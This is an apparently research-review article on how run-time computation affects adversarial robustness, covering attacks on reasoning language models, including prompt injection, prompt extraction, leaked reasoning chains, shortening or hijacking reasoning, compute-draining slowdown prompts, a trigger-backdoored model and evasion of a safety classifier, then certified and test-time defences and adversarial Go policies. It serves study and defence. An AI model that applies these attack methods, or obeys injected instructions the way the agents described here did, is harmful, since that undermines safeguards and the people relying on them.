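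A comparison of training settings suggests that more robust models don't always gain more from longer reasoning. Models fine-tuned with smaller pixel limits tended to be more accurate on altered images when they used only one reasoning token, but less accurate on clean images. Some of these models, including one trained at a limit of 4, then gained less from longer reasoning. The researchers suggest that training had already provided most of the improvement that reasoning could have. If so, hardening a model increases the gains from reasoning up to a point, then starts to reduce them.

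This study ran white-box attacks only on models that weren't reasoning at length, and tested the hardened reasoning model only on images optimised against other models. The claim that hardening lets reasoning withstand white-box attacks is therefore an inference from two sets of experiments, neither of which tested it directly.

### Attacking through the reasoning

Written reasoning makes gradient-based attacks harder because the model picks one token from many at each step, and a gradient can't pass through that choice. OpenAI's researchers got around this by tuning the attack against reasoning chains they had already collected. Some newer models, called latent reasoning models, reason in a small number of vectors, often around ten, instead of written steps. This saves computation and lets gradients pass from the answer back to the question.

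*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared latent reasoning models with models that write out their reasoning, using school mathematics problems. The attack used a gradient search to find five tokens that, placed before a problem, pushed the model towards a chosen wrong answer. Two small models that write out their reasoning kept 62% and 79% of their normal accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark, while five latent reasoning models kept at most 17%. The accuracy of one latent reasoning model, CODI, fell from 56.0% to 3.9%.

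This looks like strong evidence that written reasoning protects a model, but the smooth path may also have made the attack stronger against latent models. In a second test, the researchers used no gradients and instead placed irrelevant sentences containing numbers, taken from a fixed list, before the problems. The models with written reasoning again held up much better, which reduces that concern. The two groups were also trained differently, so the extra computation may not explain the whole gap.

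Chen, Li and colleagues also swapped reasoning between attacked and clean versions of the same question. Qwen3-0.6B, which writes out its reasoning, scored 70.7% normally and 32.3% under attack. It scored 70.3% when given the attacked question with its reasoning from the clean one, and 35.3% when given the clean question with its reasoning from the attacked one. The attack therefore did nearly all its damage by corrupting the reasoning chain. OpenAI's single soft token could leave the chain correct and change only the answer, so a defence that checks the reasoning might catch the first attack but miss the second.

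Some latent reasoning had almost no effect on the answer. Replacing the reasoning vectors with zeros in a vision model called LVR left its accuracy on clean images from one benchmark at 72%. Extra computation of this kind can't protect a model. Under a white-box image attack with a limit of 4/255, a quarter of the Attack-Bard limit, LVR's accuracy fell to 0.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the comparison model with written reasoning, did only somewhat better, falling from 42.0% to 8.7%.

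These experiments don't show how much more compute an attacker needs when the defender uses more, because they compare types of reasoning without varying the length of the written reasoning. The models are also small, and their tasks involve wrong answers to mathematics and image questions, not harmful requests.

An attacker can also bypass the model's reasoning. Some of the agent-written attacks in *Claudini* targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a reasoning model that judges whether messages are safe. These attacks were optimised for the final verdict, with the reasoning suppressed. The best one succeeded on 80% of 40 dangerous requests, compared with 48% for the best earlier method.

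## Can the attacker turn the model's reasoning against it?

Reasoning can help an attacker as well as a defender. If the attacker can read the reasoning chain, it may contain information withheld from the final answer. If the model can use tools while it reasons, the attacker may get it to do something harmful before it answers. An attacker can also cut the reasoning short so that the model makes more mistakes, or make the model reason at length about something irrelevant, which raises the defender's costs.

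### Reading the reasoning

Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped against prompt injection and extraction when they scored final answers. They also scored the reasoning chains of their open models, and counted an attack as successful if the chain contained forbidden content, regardless of what the answer said.

They expected longer chains to do worse. A chain that has exposed a secret by its hundredth token has still exposed it at its thousandth, so the chance of exposure can only rise with length. If every token carries at least a risk p of exposing forbidden content, whatever came before it, then for a chain of L tokens

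chance of exposure ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, the chance is at least 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The same formula applies to an attacker who makes repeated attempts, but here each token the defender generates counts as an attempt.

Measured robustness also fell as the models reasoned for longer. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% at 100 reasoning tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Its robustness to prompt extraction fell by roughly 60%, and the models' robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

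The direction of these results supports the argument, but they fit a constant risk per token poorly. If 10% of reasoning chains expose something within the first 100 tokens and the risk per token never changes, only about one chain in 20 million should have exposed nothing after 16,000 tokens. If robustness ended near 20%, the average risk per token after the first 100 tokens was about a tenth of the average during them.

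One possible reason is that prompts differ. The riskiest ones produce an exposure early, so those that remain are safer, just as attacks on a benchmark succeed first on the easiest requests. The risk may also change within a chain. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) criticise the use of the same formula to argue that long outputs must go wrong. They argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and that errors cluster around a few decisions, so the risk can level off once the language model has made those decisions. Their own model draws on other people's results and concerns correctness rather than the exposure of secrets, and they haven't fitted it to a single dataset.

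Harmful reasoning seems to proceed by decisions. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 reasoning chains by what each sentence did, such as overriding a refusal, finding an innocent motive for the user, or breaking a harmful task into steps. It used only chains already judged at least partly harmful, so its counts don't give the risk in an ordinary chain. But a model that has just overridden a refusal is presumably more dangerous on its next token than one that has settled on refusing. The bound depends on the lowest risk anywhere in the chain, which could be so close to zero that the bound is useless.

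Wu and colleagues also caution that unsafe text in the reasoning need not lead to a harmful outcome. Someone who plants a prompt injection usually wants to change the model's answer or actions, and gains little if the model only mentions the injected instruction in its reasoning. So the steepest fall they describe is for the attack where unsafe reasoning matters least. In prompt extraction, however, a passcode in the reasoning is as useful to the attacker as one in the answer. For harmful requests, the reasoning may contain dangerous instructions even when the model's answer is a refusal. *Chain of Risk* (2026) gives an example of this and of the reverse, in which fairly harmless reasoning led to a harmful answer.

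The conflict is clearest with personal data, because the same reasoning can protect the answer and put private details in the reasoning chain. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, gave three reasoning models a user's profile and asked whether to share particular details in situations such as booking a restaurant. As they raised the reasoning budget from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of answers that leaked nothing inappropriate rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning chains that used private data also rose, by about 12 points. Some of the gain in the answers came from a general reluctance to share, since the models also became less willing to give details that the task required.

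Telling a model to keep real data out of its reasoning doesn't help much. Green and colleagues asked models to use placeholders instead, but most of the models they tested did so in about 1% of reasoning chains or fewer. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) found that a similar instruction made no significant difference to any model tested.

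### Does hiding the chain solve the problem?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' reasoning from users, but a determined attacker can sometimes extract it. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which people tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their reasoning. Both models did so at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. At that rate of more than one success per 800 attempts, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 550 attempts, if attempts were independent.

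A hidden chain of thought can also leak information through the pattern of refusals. Otroshi Shahreza gave models invented patient records and had one patient ask whether another had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of the patients who had one and 25% of those who didn't, because it looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse. If half of all patients had a diagnosis, a refusal would raise the odds that a particular patient had one from even to three to one.

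Hiding a model's reasoning does not prevent harm that occurs while the model is reasoning. Some models can now call tools, such as a search engine or a mail program, before they finish reasoning. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools while reasoning, then counting the unsafe calls the models wrote in response to planted instructions. The robustness of Phi-4-reason fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

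The models had no real tools, so this shows only that they wrote the calls. The perfect score at 100 tokens is also less impressive because a model cut off that early has little room to write any call. Still, a real call would take effect immediately, and the model couldn't undo it by reconsidering 1,000 tokens later.

Reasoning can also make agents that do use tools more vulnerable to some attacks. In *Risky-Bench*, turning reasoning on made all four models more vulnerable to attacks hidden in the results their tools returned and to attacks in the agent's own code. The researchers attribute this to agents trusting these sources and using the extra reasoning to justify following their instructions. Noticing an attack may not be enough to make an agent resist it. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, agents discussed the injection early in their reasoning in most of the runs where they obeyed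 it and in nearly half of the runs where they resisted.

### Making the model think less

A reasoning model normally controls how long it reasons, but its input can affect that length. Zaremba and colleagues exploited this with an attack called "think less", which reduces the model's reasoning so that it makes more mistakes. They added it to a many-shot attack with 64 worked examples and compared the combination with an ordinary many-shot attack. The combined attack was clearly more successful against o1-mini and substantially reduced that model's reasoning. It had much less effect on o1-preview, although the researchers found their wording by hand and think other wordings might work better.

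The defender can detect this attack from token counts, which providers already record. A provider can flag a reply with unusually little reasoning without understanding the attack or reading the chain. It could then make the model continue, as budget forcing does. But easy questions also get short chains, so they are difficult to tell from attacks, and an attack that shortened the reasoning only slightly would be harder to spot.

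The researchers also checked whether their other attacks had worked by shortening the model's reasoning. In most cases the amount of reasoning hardly changed, and in some it increased. This matters for their main result because a high reasoning setting doesn't help a defender if any attack can switch it off.

An attacker who can tamper with a model before others use it has a more reliable method. *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) describes open models altered to reason normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input, then answer without reasoning first. Counting tokens would also reveal this tampering, but only after the attacker had used the trigger.

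Shortening the reasoning helps an attacker only where reasoning was protecting the model. On the DeepSeek-R1 models described earlier, harmful requests succeeded least often with reasoning off, so an attacker seeking harmful answers from those models would do better to leave it on.

### Making the model think about the wrong thing

Zaremba and colleagues also found a problem when the model used an unusually large amount of computation. For each requested level of reasoning, they compared the 5% of cases in which the model had used the most computation with the median case. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on average in the top 5%. They call this "nerd sniping", because the model seems to get stuck in unproductive loops. Their automated attacker sometimes found attacks that induced this by distracting the model into using far more computation than normal.

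This is consistent with the finding that more reasoning makes attacks fail, because that finding compares one setting with another, while this one compares cases within a setting. Suppose that 5% of cases confuse the model and take it the longest. At a low reasoning setting, attacks succeed in 60% of the confusing cases and 40% of the others. At a high setting, they succeed in 40% and 10%. The extra reasoning lowers the success rate in both groups, and the average falls from 41% to 11.5%, but at each setting attacks still succeed most often in the cases with the longest chains.

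The example also shows why the comparison can't establish that length causes failure. A hard problem or a confusing attack can make a model both think longer and be more likely to fail. Research on ordinary mathematics has the same difficulty, since longer answers there also tend to be less accurate. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) could not establish whether the models' answers were longer because the questions were harder or whether the length itself introduced errors.

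Comparing several reasoning chains for the same question controls for the question's difficulty. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) did this and found that shorter chains were still generally more accurate, though the share of failed steps predicted errors more consistently than length did. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 answers to each problem and traced the long ones mostly to a critical mistake near the start. On that account, much of the extra length results from earlier mistakes. It is still harmful, because the further a model had gone down a wrong path, the less likely it was to recover.

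Testing whether longer reasoning makes a model more likely to comply requires changing the length deliberately. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, using 100 harmful requests to the open model s1-32B. The model complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning to almost nothing, 51% at its natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. The prompt changed along with the length, so it may explain some of the difference, but this is still better evidence than a correlation.

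The full attack gets a model to reason at length about something harmless before it deals with the harmful request. It succeeded at least 94% of the time against four commercial models. Against GPT-5-mini, it succeeded 72% of the time at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort, but these rates are too close to tell apart with only 50 requests. The content of a model's reasoning may therefore matter more than its length, which would fit the finding in *RAPO* that models refuse more often when a larger share of their reasoning is about safety.

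### Running up the bill

A slowdown attack makes a model reason for much longer than it needs to, which costs its operator more money and makes other users wait longer. Some attackers may not care what the model answers. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, planted irrelevant but laborious tasks in material the model reads, such as a web page or a code repository. The model worked through the task in its reasoning and then usually answered the user's question about as well as it would have otherwise, so the user had little reason to suspect an attack.

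| Model or agent | Task | Normal reasoning tokens | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Questions from SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46× |
| o1 | Questions from FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13× |
| o4-mini | Working out where people think an object is | 290 | 3,530 | 12× |
| GPT-5 | Questions from FreshQA | 560 | 3,610 | 6× |
| OpenCode with Kimi K2.6 | Programming | 722 | 9,175 | 12.7× |
| Codex | Programming | 186 | 795 | 4.3× |
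| Claude Code | Programming | 225 | 622 | 2.8× |

The multipliers depend heavily on how much the model normally reasons. The attack added about 7,000 tokens to o1's reasoning on both sets of questions, and the increase was 46-fold on SQuAD only because those questions otherwise require very little reasoning. The number of added tokens is more useful than the multiplier for planning a defender's budget.

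Newer models weren't more resistant. Under attack, GPT-5 used more reasoning tokens than the older o3-mini, and Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

The attacker pays to prepare and plant the task, but not for the tokens the model then generates. Many applications charge their users a flat fee or nothing, so the company behind the application pays for those tokens, and it pays again whenever another user's question leads the model to the same page. The attack increases the defender's spending without making the model any safer.

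Paying customers can attack in the same way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a model to write short, natural-looking prompts that cause very long reasoning. Across ten models, the prompts produced six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary ones, and about 287 output tokens for each input token. In a simulation in which 10% of requests were malicious, those requests took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the service available to everyone else. On average, a malicious request therefore took about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary one. *RECUR* (2026), which drives models into repetitive loops, reports a fall of about 90% in the tokens a simulated service could process.

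These figures may not hold under other conditions. When Kumar and colleagues tested ReasoningBomb on o1 as a comparison for their own attack, the model's reasoning grew by at most a fifth.

Prompt-injection filters have trouble detecting this attack because the planted task contains nothing harmful. Kumar and colleagues tested three filters, and none flagged it. Having another model paraphrase the retrieved text worked better, reducing the reasoning to between 0.5 and 1.5 times its normal length. But accuracy was then 40% to 50%, compared with 60% without an attack.

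A hard cap on reasoning tokens would limit the bill, but a cap low enough to save much money would also cut short the reasoning that protects against other attacks. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, since an attacker who plants text on a web page can't edit the question. This wouldn't stop an attacker who is the user.

### When does another token help the attacker?

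The answer can depend entirely on whether the attacker sees the chain. In the tests by Otroshi Shahreza, Qwen3 8B leaked protected records in 55% of its answers with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it leaked them in 42% of its answers and in a further 23% of cases only in the chain. If the attacker can read a share v of the chains, the leak rate with reasoning on is

42% + v × 23%

The leak rate passes 55%, the rate without reasoning, when the attacker sees the chain about 57% of the time (v ≈ 57%). Reasoning lowers the leak rate by 13 points if the attacker never sees the chain and raises it by 10 if the attacker always sees it. Some models have no break-even point. When Apertus 8B reasoned, the leak rate in its answers alone rose from 69% to 79%, so reasoning helped the attacker even with the chain hidden.

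An extra reasoning token helps an attacker who wants a secret or a harmful action if it adds more risk through the reasoning chain than it removes from the answer. A chain that is hidden and can't call tools adds little risk itself, so the token helps mainly by distracting the model from whether it should comply, or by leading it to build on a mistake it has already made. If the model can call tools while it reasons, the risk remains even if the chain is hidden, unless something checks each call before it runs. For an attacker who only wants to run up the defender's bill, every extra token helps, and a correct answer makes the attack harder to notice.

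## What do other kinds of run-time computation buy a defender?

Models can use run-time computation for more than written reasoning. Before the first commercial reasoning models, researchers had studied votes over noisy copies of an image, repeated checks of a prompt with pieces removed, repairs to an image before classification, and deeper search in a board game. Voting and repeated checking come with mathematical guarantees, so a formula gives the benefit of extra computation. For image repair and game search, researchers have measured how well the defence works when an attacker optimises or trains against the defended system.

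### Votes over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing protects an image classifier by adding random noise that is much larger than the attacker's change and so drowns it out. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much protection this gives. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make n copies of the image and add fresh noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
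2. Run an ordinary classifier on each copy and count its answers as votes.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound, p, on the share of votes the winning label would get from an endless supply of copies.
4. If p is above one half, return the winning label with a certified radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

The certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 97.7% gives about 2. The radius is a distance between images: take the change in every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, square the changes, add them up and take the square root. No change smaller than R can alter the winning label, however much computation the attacker used to find it.

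The formula comes from the worst case for the defender. When the attacker shifts the image by a distance r, all the noisy copies shift with it, and some get a different label. Among classifiers that initially give the winning label the same share of votes, p, the worst has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, the share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

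In the defender's best case, all n copies get the same label. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on that label's true share is then p = 0.001^(1/n), because all n copies would get a label with a smaller true share less than 0.1% of the time.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on the winning share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ |
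| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ |

A thousand times as much computation certifies a radius about 2.5 times as large. If the attacker's budget is measured by the size of the change, the log-log slope is about 0.2 over the first tenfold increase in copies and 0.08 over the last. The slope keeps falling because the tails of a bell curve are so thin that each further increase in the radius requires far stronger evidence. For example, certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies.

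However, the extra votes only prove that the classifier is robust, without making it more so. Even if the classifier gave every possible image the same label, so that no change could fool it, 100,000 votes would still certify only 3.81σ, the best case above. A service that wants the protection without the proof can use far fewer votes. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an image with 100,000 copies but only 0.15 seconds to classify one with 100.

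Extra votes have one direct benefit at run time: they settle close contests, so the system declines to answer less often. It declined on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000, and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also force it to decline by choosing a change that brings the vote near a tie.

Adding noise increases the certified radius much faster than adding votes does, but it lowers accuracy. At σ = 0.25, the system classified 67% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, and it gave the right label with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 49%. At σ = 1, it classified 44% correctly and certified only 12% at a radius of 3. Even a radius of 3 is small compared with the changes made in common attacks. In the Attack-Bard images, for example, every colour value could change by as much as 16/255, which on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels can add up to a distance of about 24.

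### Checking a prompt with pieces removed

Attackers who write text don't have to keep their changes small, since nobody expects a harmful prompt to look innocent to a human reader. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) therefore bases its guarantee on the number of tokens the attacker adds. Its method, erase-and-check, uses a filter, a model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. An attacker can fool the filter by adding a string of tokens to a harmful request, so erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

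If the attacker added at most d tokens to the end, one of those versions is the original request. So if the filter classifies the original request as harmful, erase-and-check is certain to reject the attacked one, however the attacker found the added tokens.

The number of checks the defender needs depends on where the attacker can add tokens. The table shows this number for a 40-token prompt when the attacker may have added up to 20 of its tokens.

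| Position of the added tokens | How the checks grow (n = prompt length) | Checks in this example |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | in proportion to d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | in proportion to n × d | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | roughly as n^d | about 620 billion |

When the attacker adds tokens at the end, each extra token of protection requires one more check but multiplies the number of possible additions by the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, 21 checks cover more than 10^89 different strings, far more than any attacker could search. But the attacker can write a 21-token string, which takes almost no extra effort and falls outside the guarantee. The budget that matters is therefore length, and the defender's checks grow in proportion to the attacker's tokens, with a slope of about 1.

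Scattered tokens take the defender much longer to guard against. Kumar and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small and fast language model, as the filter, and needed 0.32 seconds per prompt to guard against two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. Tripling the number of tokens multiplied the time by 88, a slope of about 0.25. They knew of no existing attack that scatters its tokens this way, and included the case to show that the method could cover it.

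The guarantee depends on how well the filter recognises plain harmful requests. Llama 2, prompted to act as the filter, recognised 92% of 520 such requests, and a DistilBERT model trained for the job recognised all 120 in its test set. Those are also the certified detection rates for any attack that only adds tokens and stays within the limit. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that reword the request, as PAIR does, because erasing tokens may not recover anything the filter recognises.

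Each check is also another chance to reject a harmless prompt by mistake. Erasing the word "not", for example, can turn harmless advice into a harmful instruction. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 version still accepted 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%. When the erased block could be anywhere, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster, and the researchers stopped at 12 tokens. DistilBERT stayed more accurate, probably because its training data included safe prompts with pieces missing. The guarantee doesn't cover these figures, which were measured on ordinary safe prompts.

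A defender can save computation by giving up the guarantee. When Kumar and colleagues checked a random 30% of the erased versions, they still caught more than 90% of prompts attacked with a version of GCG, in under 0.03 seconds each. If only the fully restored request could set off the filter, a 30% sample would have caught about 30%, so the attack must often stop working when part of it is missing. But the researchers optimised the attack against the filter alone. An attacker who knew about the erasing could look for strings that still work with pieces missing, which might lower the detection rate.

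### Repairing the input before answering

Attacks on image classifiers are a well-documented example of what can happen when an attacker does take such a defence into account. An adaptive test-time defence runs a new optimisation for every image it receives. It either alters the image to try to remove the attacker's changes, or adjusts the classifier's internal activity before it answers. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine such defences using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

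The table gives robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly. It gives run-time computation as a multiple of what the same classifier uses without the defence.

| What the defence does at run time | Run-time cost | Reported robust accuracy | Robust accuracy when Croce and colleagues attacked it | Same classifier without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
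| Passes features through a layer designed to settle into a stable state | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Makes one correction to the image, guided by a helper network | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Alters the image to raise confidence in the first label chosen | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Alters the image until a detector no longer sees an attack | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Alters the image to weaken the first label chosen | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
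| Corrects the activity in each layer | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Alters the image using comparisons with other images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Alters the image until differently edited copies get matching answers | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255, except against the defence that corrects each layer, where the limit was 2/255. The 34.5% for that defence comes from Croce and colleagues' reconstruction of it, but its developers had reported about 50%.

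More computation didn't guarantee more protection. The most compute-intensive defence used 518 times the computation and gained 3.7 percentage points. Four of the nine defences weakened the classifier, though one did so by only a single point. The one large gain, from 0% to 33.7%, was on a classifier that started with no robustness. Classifiers hardened during training scored between 49% and 67% in the same table without extra run-time computation.

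The defence that multiplied run-time computation by eight appeared to work without protecting anything. It raises the classifier's confidence in the label it has already chosen, which cannot change the label. But because confidence is then high for almost every input, the defence hides the small changes in confidence that many attacks use to decide which way to adjust the image. Croce and colleagues switched to an attack that uses only the final label, and it worked equally well with and without the defence.

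Several of the original evaluations created their attacks against the classifier without the defence, then tested the defended classifier on the resulting images. This can work, but a popular attack program returns the original image whenever its attack fails. When the underlying classifier was already robust, most of the "attacked" images were therefore unaltered, and the evaluations credited the defence for labelling them correctly.

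Optimising through a defence that uses a lot of compute makes each of the attacker's steps take more compute too, as with soft tokens tuned on long reasoning chains. That alone would give a slope of about 1. But the attacker can often plan against a substitute that takes less compute, while the defender has to run the full defence on every image. One of the defences makes 20 corrections to each image, and Croce and colleagues prepared their attack on a version that makes five. For the defence with the stable layer, they prepared stronger attacks on the plain classifier, without using any part of the defence.

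These results concern nine particular defences for small images, and Croce and colleagues still considered the general approach promising. Their main recommendation was to design a new attack for each defence, because the most effective attack differed between defences.

### Searching further ahead in Go

Computer Go is a closer parallel to a reasoning model, because extra computation greatly improves ordinary performance. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, KataGo also searches possible continuations, and its search budget is the number of positions it visits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that the network alone plays like a weak professional, and that KataGo becomes stronger than any human at more than about 128 visits per move.

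Researchers trained a network, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights, and in games it could only make legal moves. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search, but 15% when KataGo visited eight positions per move. A version that simulated KataGo's search more accurately won 88% of games at eight visits per move but 8% at 16.

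Wang and colleagues then blocked early passing and trained a second adversary, which exploited a much deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Human beginners can beat this adversary, so it doesn't win by playing well in general. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, or 10% using a later, higher estimate of KataGo's training computation.

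| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits throughout, and more visits did not help it.

When an adversary's win rate falls from 97% to 72%, it needs about 2.8 games to have the same chance of at least one win as it previously had in a single game. KataGo's search grew about 2,400-fold between those two win rates, so the slope is about 0.13. This estimate is rough because it treats games as independent and Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at the highest setting. But the true slope would have to be several times larger to approach parity.

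Search did increase the computation needed to train the attacker. The adversary trained against progressively deeper search, up to 131,072 visits, and each of those games required KataGo's full search. As a result, training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, even though it played less than 2% as many games. Reusing the attack took far less computation. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and won 14 of 15 online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance.

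### Why search helped but didn't solve the problem

KataGo would never make a mistake if it could search every continuation, but its search budget is limited, so it relies on its network to choose which moves to examine and to judge the positions where it stops. In games against the ring attack, the network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Search can correct this error only if it follows the right line of play as far as the capture.

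Wang and colleagues tested this on ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win that game. It found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000. More search therefore improved KataGo's judgement of the positions. A higher win rate alone wouldn't have proved this, because the adversary could also have been worse at predicting an opponent that searches more.

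The attacker can respond by setting the trap earlier. In 25 games against KataGo with less search, the decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture, compared with 8.4 moves in 25 games that the fully trained adversary won against KataGo with 10 million visits. If the search has to consider five replies at each turn, seeing two moves further takes 25 times as many visits, while the attacker only has to arrange a slightly longer sequence. Selection may explain some of the difference, because KataGo with more search loses only when the trap is well hidden, but the adversary was still winning most of its games.

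In five further positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits. The extra computation depended on the same mistaken judgement it was supposed to correct. Similarly, longer reasoning didn't help a model that had misread an image.

### Search on hardened Go programs

If the network's judgement is the problem, training might fix it and make search more effective. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from positions with these rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked the resulting versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They also hardened their own copy of KataGo over nine rounds, alternately training it to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the updated copy.

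The hardened programs defended well against attacks they had already faced. By May 2024, for example, KataGo had cut one ring attack's win rate from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. But Tseng and colleagues could always train another adversary that won, usually with a new variation on the ring attack.

The table shows how much extra search helped against these adversaries. The slopes come from the same rough calculation as before.

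| Program and adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, original ring attack | 4,096 to 10 million | 97% to 72% | 0.13 |
| KataGo of December 2023, retrained ring attack | 4,096 to 65,536 | 65% to 27% | 0.43 |
| KataGo of May 2024, new ring attack | 4,096 to 65,536 | 75% to 56% | 0.19 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final adversary from those rounds | 4,096 to 65,536 | 59% to 42% | 0.18 |
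| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 to 4,096 | 81% to 4% | 1.8 |

The slopes are somewhat higher for the hardened programs, which would fit the hypothesis that run-time computation helps robust models more. But the tests used different ranges of search, and the slopes differ far more between adversaries than between programs. In two tests of the same hardened KataGo, extra search strongly favoured the defender in one and the attacker in the other. The adversary that search defeated was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, and the one that survived was trained with 26%.

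Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the weakness came from the type of network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have trouble following a large ring. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original adversary, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, a new version won 78% at 65,536 visits. That further training took the equivalent of about 409 days on one graphics processor, compared with 563 for training the program itself.

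Tseng and colleagues suggest comparing the extra search a program needs to beat an adversary with the extra search it needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. All of the hardened programs needed more extra search to beat their strongest adversaries than to beat the fixed copy. Tseng and colleagues also propose scoring a defence by the adversary against which extra search helps least, since an attacker can choose that adversary. By that standard, the slope is below 0.2 for three of the four versions of KataGo in the table.

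## Who gains when both sides spend more on training?

Hardening KataGo took extra computation once, during training, while deeper search takes extra computation on every move. Developers of language models face the same choice. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, because training includes a backward pass. Training on a billion tokens therefore takes about as much computation as adding 1,000 reasoning tokens to each of three million answers. A popular assistant soon gives more answers than that, after which training uses less computation overall if it gives the same protection.

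Training can also make later reasoning more useful, as it did for the vision model that gained from longer reasoning only after researchers had hardened its encoder. But attackers can also train a model to write attacks and use it many times, instead of starting a new search for every input.

### Training small classifiers to resist attacks

Howe and colleagues used classifiers that choose between two labels in most of their experiments, so they didn't need a judge to decide whether an attack had worked. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's answer from right to wrong. They tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The six classification tasks included spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, picking the less harmful of two conversations, and checking whether two passwords matched.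 They also tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests.

All three main attacks added text to the end of the prompt. RandomToken tried ten random tokens at a time until a set worked or the budget ran out. GCG used gradients to tune ten tokens. BEAST, which needs no gradients, built a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step.

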